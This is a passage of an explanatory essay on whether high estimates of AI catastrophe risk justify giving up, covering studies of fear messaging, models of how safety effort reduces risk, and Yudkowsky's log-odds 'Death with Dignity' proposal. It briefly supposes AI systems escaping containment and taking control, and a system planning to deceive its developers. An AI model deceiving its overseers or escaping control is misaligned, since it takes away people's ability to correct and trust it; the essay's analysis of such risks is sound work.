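Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or human genetic modification, though they never explicitly agreed not to, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that people will hold back AI, which promises much more money and military power than cloning does. A company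 that stops alone may well change little except which company wins the race, but that doesn't settle whether governments could coordinate a wider halt.

### It is too late

A p(doom) without a date is not evidence that time has run out. A 90% risk by 2100 may leave decades to act, while a 90% risk by 2029 would leave very little time.

Yudkowsky has argued that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that people who reason like this tend to treat any finite delay as zero. A year's delay would give 8 billion people another year of life, even if the catastrophe still followed. It would also give researchers time to make progress and governments time to change their policies. Public opinion can change quickly too, as it did on Covid in February 2020. In December 2022, Grace found that AI safety researchers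 hardly discussed slowing AI down, but less than four years later Sanders was working on a bill to pause it.

Some projects may be too slow to prevent a catastrophe. A program that takes ten years to train alignment researchers will not help if superintelligence arrives in three. Short timelines are a reason to choose faster measures, and they justify doing nothing only if no measure is fast enough.

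### When giving up would be rational

Giving up is rational when the change a person or a society can achieve is too small to justify the effort. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant gave an extreme example. Let *N* be 10¹⁰⁰, and suppose that working hard would raise humanity's odds of survival from 1 in 10ᴺ to 5 in 10ᴺ. The work would make survival five times as likely, but it would not be worth doing, because both probabilities are practically zero.

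The same participant thought a 1 in 100 chance of survival was dire but far too high to justify humanity giving up. Raising that chance from 1% to 1.1% would save as many lives in expectation as raising it from 50% to 50.1%, so low odds are no reason to stop unless they also make progress harder or the work is likely to backfire.

### Do frightening messages make people passive?

People also give up when giving up isn't rational. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short account of a post by Yudkowsky, people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that the chances are good, which tends to corrupt their other beliefs. Yudkowsky proposes that they aim to raise the log-odds of survival instead of aiming for survival itself, so that they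 have something to achieve even when survival is unlikely.

The most direct experiment on AI found no sign that fear paralyzes people. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one, or one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised the share who rated the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and it increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for regulation, and their effects did not differ significantly. The frightening and hopeful articles each made readers somewhat more inclined to look for information and talk to others about the risks. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also measured intentions rather than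 behavior and used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone may explain the differences.

A less controlled study supports the same conclusion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who attend such talks are not typical. The question was also about AI "developed unimpeded", so a higher estimate was no reason to doubt that impeding it would help.

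Getting people to act is harder than getting them to worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last of six themes. The method only ranks messages against each other, and there was no control group, so the messages about extinction could have raised willingness to act, lowered it or left it unchanged.

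Even the issue of jobs may not bring people into politics. In an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found that political narratives about AI and the economy changed people's views on policy but made them less willing to mobilize. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey of 2,440 American adults in which reading that human-level AI could arrive within a few years left people's policy preferences essentially unchanged.

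Climate researchers have studied gloomy messages for longer, with mixed results. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased sharing of climate information the most. But about half of the eleven interventions reduced tree planting, which takes more effort than sharing, so people's willingness to share a message is poor evidence that it will lead them to do anything else.

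*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) advises campaigners to reconsider doom-laden messages. In the study, 521 British adults saw a simulated social media feed containing both doom-laden and ordinary climate headlines. Participants who found the doom headlines more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions. For each extra point of perceived manipulation on a seven-point scale, intentions were 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, and the study's other results cast doubt on a causal link. A training video raised the average manipulation rating from 4.40 to 5.34, which should have lowered intentions by about 0.12 points if perceived manipulation weakened them. But average intentions were 3.28 without the video and 3.32 with it. Everyone saw doom headlines, so the experiment could not test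 whether the headlines themselves discouraged anyone.

People's willingness to act may depend more on what they think they can do than on how bad they think things are. *Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis of climate studies, found that people who were hopeful about specific actions were more engaged. General hope had only a weak association with engagement, and people whose hope rested on denying the problem were less engaged. In Johanna's experiment, readers who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. Research on beliefs about the end of the world, described by the UCI School of Social Ecology, fits this pattern. People who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. Those who thought divine forces were in control, a position much like that of Cicero's patient, were less likely to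 support prevention. These findings are mostly correlations, and none of the experiments compared a message that catastrophe is 90% likely with a message that it is 10% likely or that nothing can be done.

### Advice for frightened people

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, considers catastrophe very likely but still tells readers that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He recommends plans that would also suit a normal future, partly because one could happen and partly because people who haven't prepared for it become anxious as it approaches. He mentions RAND Corporation employees who planned for nuclear war during the Cold War and didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live that long.

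Mowshowitz advises people to keep saving. Money is useful in many possible futures, and in an emergency an American can empty a retirement account for a 10% penalty plus tax. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage, since someone who borrows until 2033 may well be alive then and have to repay. He would change this advice only for someone who is very confident that the world will soon be transformed and has a good way to spend the money before then, and he doesn't think such confidence is warranted. The case for saving depends on when catastrophe is expected as well as how likely it is. A person who puts the risk at 90% over fifty years has almost as much use for savings in the next decade as anyone else, while someone who expects catastrophe within three years has much less.

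He also encourages people to have children if they want them, and would answer a child's questions honestly without stressing that the child may not grow up. He thinks living only for pleasure feels empty after a few months. He warns people who want to help against burning out, and against taking a job in AI without thinking hard about its effects, because people who enter the industry to make it safer usually end up making AI more capable.

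## At what level of risk does extra effort buy the most safety?

Whether low odds of survival make progress harder depends on how effort lowers the risk. Some efforts would reduce the risk most when it is about 50%, others when catastrophe is nearly certain, and others when the world is already fairly safe. A donor who puts the risk at 90% therefore has to judge which kind of effort a given project is.

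### Effort that multiplies the odds

The logistic success curve is an S-shaped graph of the probability of survival against effort. It is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends. A given effort multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. For example, a 10% chance of survival is odds of 1 to 9, and an effort that doubles them to 2 to 9 raises the chance to 2/11, or 18.2%. The same effort would raise survival from 1% to 2.0%, from 50% to 66.7%, from 90% to 94.7% and from 99% to 99.5%.

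For a small effort, the gain in the probability of survival, *s*, is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This product is 0.25 when *s* is 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same effort therefore achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%, but less than three times as much as at 10% or 90%. For people whose estimates fall between 10% and 90%, the curve is only a weak reason to care which end of that range they are at. It is much more discouraging for someone who puts the risk at 99%, which is why Yudkowsky prefers to measure progress in log-odds, which make the curve a straight line.

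Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amber has invested in a drone startup whose boss doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him some tips, arguing that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that the odds against the project are more like 1,000,000 to 1. Polite advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. She would gladly help a project that started with a 15% chance, which the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise to 47%.

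The dialogue presents the curve as a rule of thumb, without data. Uncertainty about how hard the problem is gives a better reason to believe in the curve. Suppose humanity survives if people do enough safety work, but nobody knows how much is enough. Extra work then makes the difference only if the amount required is slightly more than people would have done anyway. If someone's beliefs about the required amount form a bell-shaped curve, extra work is most likely to make the difference when the amount people would have done anyway is near the middle of the bell, where the chance of survival is about 50%.

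A p(doom) of 50% can also come from uncertainty between two extremes. A forecaster might think alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or extremely hard, with a 1% chance. Doubling the odds of survival would add half a percentage point in the easy world and one point in the hard world, an average of about 0.7. A forecaster with the same p(doom) who was confident that the problem was of middling difficulty would expect a gain of 16.7 points from the same effort.

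### Effort that removes a share of the risk

If extra effort removes a fixed share of the risk, it reduces risk most where the risk is highest. For example, a containment system that stopped one in ten of the AIs that would otherwise escape and take control would remove a tenth of the risk. That is 1 percentage point when the risk is 10%, 9 points at 90% and 9.9 points at 99%. By comparison, doubling the odds of avoiding catastrophe when the risk is 99% would reduce it by only about 1 point.

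Jones built his economic model of AI risk on this assumption. In his baseline case, spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years then removes about 3.3% of the total risk. That is about 0.03 percentage points at Jones's baseline risk of 1%, and it would be about three points at a risk of 90% if the same share applied. The best level of spending also rises with the risk, from 8.3% of GDP when the risk is 0.5% to 15.8% when it is 1%. Jones had no measurement of how effective such spending would be, so he tried values from useless to almost completely effective.

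This model's weak point is its assumption that the share stays fixed. A forecaster may put the risk at 90% because she expects AIs to be clever enough to defeat most barriers. In that case, a containment system that would stop a tenth of escapes by less capable AIs might stop almost none.

### Conditions that must all hold

To survive, humanity might need both a working alignment method and developers who all use it. Suppose the chance of finding a method is 50% and the chance that every developer would use it is 20%. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Research that made finding a method certain would raise it to only 20%, because some developer would probably still ignore the method. If the chance that everyone would use it were 90%, the same research would raise survival from 45% to 90%, a gain more than four times as large.

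*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes a case in which humanity faces several independent disasters and must survive all of them. Each dollar adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving the disaster it goes to. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first change raises the overall chance of survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, and the second raises it only to 3.2%.

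Most people don't see this. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters. They sensibly gave more to the disasters that responded best to money, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. The same pattern appeared when the task was reworded to emphasize survival, across 2,072 participants in all.

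Their result is about how to divide money within one world, and it does not imply that effort achieves more in worlds where survival is unlikely. Raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 4% to 9% more than doubles humanity's overall chance of survival, but adds only two percentage points to it, because the other disaster still has a 60% chance of killing everyone.

The table compares the three models. The last column assumes that two equally reliable conditions must both hold, and that effort makes one of them 5 percentage points more reliable. The amount of effort differs between the models, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

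| Risk before the effort | Points gained by doubling the odds of survival | Points gained by removing a tenth of the risk | Points gained by strengthening one of two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 (the most possible) |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Evidence about how safety efforts succeed and fail could help people choose between the models. The logistic curve would look right if teams on comparable engineering problems mostly failed until they had done a certain amount of work and mostly succeeded after that. The proportional model would gain support if a barrier kept catching the same share of escapes when tested on more capable AIs. It would gain more if different barriers failed independently, so that each could catch what the others missed. A model in which several conditions must all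 hold would fit better if investigators of near misses kept finding that one missing precaution had undone several good ones.

No such evidence yet settles the question for superintelligence, and different projects may fit different models. The reasons behind a high estimate help show which model fits. A pessimist who expects companies to race ahead whatever researchers discover should expect little from further discoveries until someone changes how the companies behave. If the pessimist instead thinks companies would use a good method but nobody has found one, the lack of research progress is what limits safety.

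### How long would the rescued future last?

Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth more if humanity then survives for a million years than if it dies out a century later. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of risk therefore weaken one popular case for reducing it. His estimates cover extinction from any cause, and he considers a risk of 20% per century pessimistic.

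Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and each century that humanity survives has the value *v*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

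Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which comes to *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving the risk gains the same amount of future whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and 10% of a five-century future is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but the future at stake is fifty centuries long, so the gain is still half a century.

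Pessimism reduces the value of effort more if effort lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If each century is better than the last, with the tenth worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth five centuries at 2% risk and half a century at 20%. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at 20%.

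Half a century of everyone's lives is still an enormous benefit. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, fighting poverty, but he accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Perhaps humanity has to get through a few dangerous centuries, after which it will be safe for a very long time. If the danger lasts *N* centuries and the safe future afterwards is worth *V*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth approximately

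*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

The term (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. If this century is the only dangerous one, the term equals 1, and the effort is worth nine times as much at a risk of 90% as at 10%. With two dangerous centuries, the effort is worth most when each carries a risk of 50%, and with ten, when each carries a risk of 10%. In general, the effort is worth most at a risk of 1/*N* per century. This level falls as *N* grows because more dangerous centuries mean more chances to lose whatever the effort saved.

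Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life is likely to follow, it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left. The length of the danger matters in the same way for humanity. At a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

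Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Pessimists usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds their accounts too vague to explain such a large fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. As for settling other planets, he doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

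He leaves the most important argument here to a footnote. Many people expect the danger to be temporary because they think an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from later threats. One reader of a summary by Riley Harris complained that ignoring this argument made the opposing view a straw man. Another replied that one paper could not cover everything and that the idea of an AI that fixes everything forever was far from proven.

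Someone can share this second reader's doubts and still reject Thorstad's conclusion. Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of lasting two centuries and then falling to 0.1%, and a 90% chance of staying at 20% forever. The one-tenth cut is then worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times what it would be worth if the danger were certain to last. If the chance of a safe future were one in a million instead of 10%, it would add almost nothing to the value of the cut. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against people who are nearly certain that the danger will continue.

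### Should people at high risk pay more?

Money is worth less to someone who will probably die before spending it, so people whose risk is already high are willing to pay more for the same small reduction in risk. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996).

In a puzzle about Russian roulette, a player holds a six-chamber revolver to his head and can pay to remove one bullet. People tend to value this more when the gun holds one bullet than when it holds four, because removing the only bullet makes them completely safe. But the chance of death falls by one-sixth in both cases. Pratt and Zeckhauser think a rational player should pay more when there are four bullets, because he will still have an even chance of dying after he pays, and he can't use the money if he dies. If the value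 of his life were proportional to his wealth, he would pay a third of his wealth to go from four bullets to three, but only a sixth to go from one to none.

The rule for small reductions is easy to derive. Let *p* be the risk of death, and suppose that the person has no wish to leave bequests, so money is worthless to him if he dies. Cutting the risk by a small amount *ε* brings a benefit of *ε* × *L*, where *L* is the value to him of being alive. Paying *m* dollars hurts him only if he survives, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *m* × *u*, where *u* is the value of a dollar to him while alive. The most he would pay is the amount that makes the two equal:

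*m* = *εL* / ((1 − *p*)*u*)

Willingness to pay is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − *p*). This factor is 10 at a risk of 90% and about 1.1 at 10%. Someone who would pay $1,000 to reduce his risk from 10% to 9.9% would pay $9,000 to reduce it from 90% to 89.9%.

Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, get the same rule for people who have no heirs and can't insure against dying, but show that it can reverse for people who care about their heirs. A parent who dies loses decades of future earnings, so the family may need the parent's savings more after the death than before it. In that case, a higher risk of death makes the parent less willing to spend the savings on safety. Survey evidence is also mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study by Smith and Desvousges, in which bids were in most cases larger when the initial risk was smaller.

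Even if the rule describes individuals correctly, it is a doubtful guide for a society. A dying patient may reasonably spend nearly everything on a slim chance of a cure. But public money comes from taxpayers, most of whom will survive and have other uses for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore want governments to remove the dead-anyway effect from their calculations. They argue that equally wealthy people who didn't yet know which of them would fall ill would want the last dollar to buy the same reduction in risk for everyone, whether their risk was high or low.

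This argument doesn't fully apply to an AI catastrophe, because the taxpayers would be in the same danger as everyone else. Even if the risk were 90%, so that most of them would never need the money later, they could still enjoy it before the catastrophe. In Jones's model, society funds safety by consuming less in the years before the danger arrives, and that loss is certain whatever the risk is. The optimal budget grows with the risk because there is more risk to remove, and the dead-anyway effect plays no part. The effect is more relevant to investments that pay off only after the danger has passed, such as a pension fund or a power station designed to last fifty years. It makes sense to give these up more readily when survival is unlikely.

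Disagreement about the risk is another problem. A government that multiplied its safety budget by nine because its advisers put the risk at 90% would also be spending the money of citizens who put it at 10%. If those citizens were right, they would probably survive, but the extra spending would have left them poorer.

### Surviving and flourishing

People who want the long-term future to go well can try to make survival more likely, or they can try to improve the future that survivors would have. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a report in a series called *Better Futures*, compares the two with a simple formula:

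value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*

*S* is the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. Forethought, a research group, uses "existential catastrophe" to mean any event that guarantees a nearly worthless future, whether or not AI causes it. *F* is how good the future will be if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve. If people survived but a dictator ruled them forever, *F* might be very low.

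Because the formula multiplies *S* and *F*, raising either is worth more when the other is high. Forethought suggests 80% for *S* (survival) and 10% for *F* (flourishing) as an illustration. One extra percentage point of survival then adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, while one extra point of flourishing adds 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, which is eight times as much. If effort instead closes the same share of each number's gap to 100%, improving flourishing is worth 36 times as much, because *F* also has a much larger gap.

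The estimates of *S* that Forethought considers reasonable go no lower than 65%. For a pessimist who puts *S* at 10%, a point of flourishing is worth 0.001, an eighth as much as before. The value of a point of survival depends only on *F*, so it doesn't change. If *F* is also 10%, the two are worth the same, and if *F* is 50%, a point of survival is worth five times as much. A high p(doom) therefore favors working on survival, but only because it reduces the value of working on flourishing.

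Forethought adds that worlds which narrowly escape catastrophe may be worth less than they seem. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. The average *F* is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, the world is 95% likely to be badly run, because catastrophes are far more common in badly run worlds. The expected *F* of the rescued world is then 1.9%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average would suggest.

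This correction is smaller if the risk is high in both worlds. If the risk is 85% in the well-run world and 95% in the badly run one, people learn little from a near miss about which world they are in, and the expected *F* falls only from 10% to 9.5%. The correction is therefore largest for people who think that catastrophe mostly threatens badly run worlds, and very small for those who think superintelligence would be almost as dangerous in competent hands.

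The formula leaves out how hard it is to raise either number. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancel out. Flourishing therefore keeps its large advantage in scale when the chance of survival is 80%. When that chance and *F* are both 10%, the advantage is gone and the choice depends entirely on the two guesses. Forethought considers its guess about tractability the least certain number in its argument.

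## Should progress be measured in log-odds of survival?

In April 2022 Yudkowsky proposed that people who think humanity is near the flat bottom of the logistic curve, where the probability of survival is close to zero, should measure their progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, or log-odds. The unit is useful for tracking progress and perhaps for morale, but it can mislead people who use it to choose between gambles or to divide money between problems.

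### The "Death With Dignity" post

Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log-odds of survival in a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

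One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. He thought that, at best, they might warn an AI company's managers that a new system could be planning to deceive them. The managers would have no known way to fix the system and would have rivals close behind, so they would carry on and everyone would die. Yudkowsky considered this more dignified than dying with no warning. He also gave some credit to researchers who tried to produce a warning and failed.

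He then defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival. By this measure, a project that doubles a very small chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to 0%. This gives even the most pessimistic people a goal they can reach.

Yudkowsky published the post on April 1, which left many readers unsure whether he meant it. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke, and he answers, "Why, of course!" A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, that only the title and this answer were jokes. MIRI was still trying to reduce the risk, and it did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. But Yudkowsky's pessimism was real, and he seriously suggested that other pessimists adopt the same goal.

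The "0%" was not literal either, and readers disagreed about what it stood for. The colleague would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky's true estimate was as low as one in a billion. Both 0.1% and one in a billion look hopeless as percentages, but they are far apart in log-odds. Reaching an even chance of survival takes about ten doublings of the odds from 0.1% and about thirty from one in a billion.

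### How the unit works

If *s* is the probability of survival, then

log-odds = log₂(*s* / (1 − *s*))

The result is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The last column of the table assumes that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

| Chance of survival | Odds of survival | Log-odds (bits) | Chance after one more bit | Expected lives saved by that bit |
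|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 | 0.2% | 8 million |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 | 2.0% | 78 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 | 18.2% | 655 million |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.6 | 40.0% | 1.2 billion |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 1.33 billion |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.6 | 85.7% | 857 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 | 94.7% | 379 million |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 99.5% | 40 million |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 50% takes about 6.6 doublings of the odds. Seven doublings would raise the chance from 1% to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4%, 39.3% and then 56.4%. The first three add only 6.5 percentage points in total, while the last three add 42.5. Someone who watched only the percentage might conclude after three doublings that the work was failing, even though the later gains depend on the earlier ones.

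Log-odds also make it easier to divide credit. Suppose the chance of survival starts at 10% and two teams each double the odds. The first team to finish raises the chance by 8.2 points, to 18.2%, and the second raises it by 12.6 points, to 30.8%. The teams did equally good work, and in log-odds each gets one bit of credit regardless of the order.

Measuring progress in log-odds only works for efforts that multiply the odds of survival. If the risk is 99%, a containment system that removes a tenth of it adds 3.6 bits, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10.9%. An equally good system added afterwards removes a tenth of the remaining risk but adds only 1.0 bit. When efforts each remove a fixed share of the risk, the gain in bits from each one depends on the order in which they are added at least as much as the gain in percentage points does.

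### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

A higher probability of survival always has higher log-odds. If one plan gives humanity a 1.2% chance and another gives it 1.5%, the second is better in either unit. The ranking can depend on the unit when a plan's result is uncertain and someone averages over the possible results.

Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a gamble would change it to either 0.01% or 3% with equal probability. The overall chance with the gamble is

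0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.505%

If the chance of survival is 1%, a gamble that is equally likely to change it to 0.01% or 3% raises the average chance to about 1.5%, which means about 40 million more expected survivors. But the gamble lowers the average log-odds from −6.6 bits to −9.2 bits, because 0.01% is −13.3 bits and 3% is −5.0 bits. Someone who tried to maximize average log-odds would turn down the gamble, even if the alternative were a certain 0.2% chance of survival.

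This happens because the logarithm counts a fall from 1% to 0.01% as a loss of 6.7 bits, but a rise from 1% to 3% as a gain of only 1.6. Above 50%, the bias reverses. If the chance of survival is 99%, an even gamble between 97% and 99.99% lowers the overall chance to about 98.5% but raises the average log-odds from 6.6 to 9.2 bits. So a person who maximized average log-odds would be too cautious when survival was unlikely and too reckless when it was likely. They would also refuse a gamble with a 99% chance of making humanity almost safe and a 1% chance of certain doom, because any chance of certain doom makes the average minus infinity.

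Averaging log-odds can even make knowledge look harmful. Suppose people don't know whether humanity's chance of survival is 0.01% or 3%, and think the two are equally likely. Their overall estimate is 1.505%, or −6.0 bits of log-odds. If a free test could reveal the answer, their average log-odds after taking it would be −9.2 bits. By this measure they should avoid the test, although learning the answer would not make anyone less safe and might help them decide what to do.

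An early commenter on the post raised this problem with slightly different numbers. The remedy is to average the probabilities and then convert the result to log-odds. This gives the gamble a score of −6.0 bits, which is correctly higher than −6.6. But someone who does this has already compared the options by probability, so the conversion adds nothing to the decision.

A reply in the same discussion defended log-odds by comparing them to a gambler's money. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything the gambler owns and a 49% chance of bankruptcy has a positive expected return. But a gambler who took it ten times would have about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. Gamblers who expect many more bets do better to risk a small share of their money each time. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve humanity's odds should be careful not to lose the trust, skills and institutions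 they would need to use them. On this view, log-odds are a short-term guide, and the ultimate goal is still a higher probability of survival.

The comparison holds if enough opportunities remain. Suppose later work would double the odds of survival six more times whether or not anyone took the gamble. Without the gamble, the chance of survival would rise from 1% to 39.3%. With it, the chance would end up at either 0.6% or 66.4%, an average of 33.5%, so refusing would be better. If only five doublings remained, the gamble would still be slightly better, with an average chance of 25.0% against 24.4% without it.

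However, anyone who is sure that six more doublings of the odds are coming should put humanity's chance of survival at 39.3%, not 1%, because an honest forecast already allows for future work. Someone whose 1% already allows for everything people are likely to do later can compare the gamble's probabilities directly, as long as those also allow for later work.

### Bits and lives

According to the table, one more bit saves 17 times as many lives when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 1%. This difference matters a great deal to a donor dividing a budget between problems, but not to one choosing between two projects that address the same problem from the same starting point.

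Imagine two islands with a million people each. Everyone on the first has a 1% chance of surviving a volcanic eruption, and everyone on the second has a 50% chance of surviving a flood. A donor can afford to double the odds of survival on one island. Either choice raises the log-odds of survival by one bit, but it saves about 9,800 people in expectation on the first island and about 167,000 on the second.

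If the same people instead had to survive both disasters, the donor should spend the money on the eruption, as in Elga and colleagues' problem. Doubling the odds of surviving the eruption would raise the overall chance of survival from 0.5% to 0.99%, while doubling the odds of surviving the flood would raise it only to 0.67%. Counting the bits gained on each disaster separately wrongly rates the two options as equal, both in this case and in the previous one.

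Maximizing average bits can also lead people to neglect the possible worlds in which they could do the most good. Suppose a pessimist is 90% sure that the problem is hard and humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the problem is easier and survival is 50% likely. One project would double the odds of survival only if the problem is hard, and another would double them only if it is easier. The first adds 0.9 bits on average and saves about 7 million lives in expectation. The second adds only 0.1 bits but saves about 133 million. The pessimist can choose the second project while still thinking the problem is probably hard, so the choice doesn't require the kind of wishful thinking Yudkowsky warns against.

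Yudkowsky did not treat every bit as equally valuable. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%. Now that he thought it was much lower, he was trying a little less hard. That makes sense if the goal is to raise the probability of survival, but it would make little sense if a bit were worth the same whatever the starting odds. As one reader pointed out, people can measure their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar does them the same amount of good.

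### Microdooms

The main alternative to log-odds is to count absolute changes in risk. A microdoom is a one in a million probability of existential catastrophe, so lowering the risk by one percentage point averts 10,000 microdooms, whether it falls from 70% to 69% or from 20% to 19%. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* values this at $40 million, assuming a good global health charity can save a life for $5,000.

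Microdooms can safely be averaged. In the example above, the gamble has an even chance of adding 9,900 microdooms or averting 20,000. On average it averts 5,050, which matches the rise in the chance of survival from 1% to 1.505%. Two people can also agree on how many microdooms a project averts even if one expects 10²⁰ future people and the other expects 10⁴⁰.

They may disagree if they differ about how long the danger will last, because the microdoom covers all future existential risk. Work that gets humanity safely through the next decade averts far fewer microdooms if the same danger returns every decade.

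*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives three estimates of what one person's career contributes. The estimate of 49 microdooms comes from a model in which 350 people already work in the field and each additional researcher achieves less than the last. If 1,100 people already work in the field, the same model gives about 16. A simpler model, in which each additional person reduces risk by the same amount and expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 reduces it by ten percentage points in total, gives about 10 per career.

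Under the remaining model's assumptions, the existing 350 people together remove ten percentage points of risk, or 100,000 microdooms, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. They avert an average of 286 microdooms each, but the median researcher averts only 31. Even someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, slightly less than the average, because a few people at the top do so much. A student who used the average to choose a career would probably overestimate their own contribution about ninefold.

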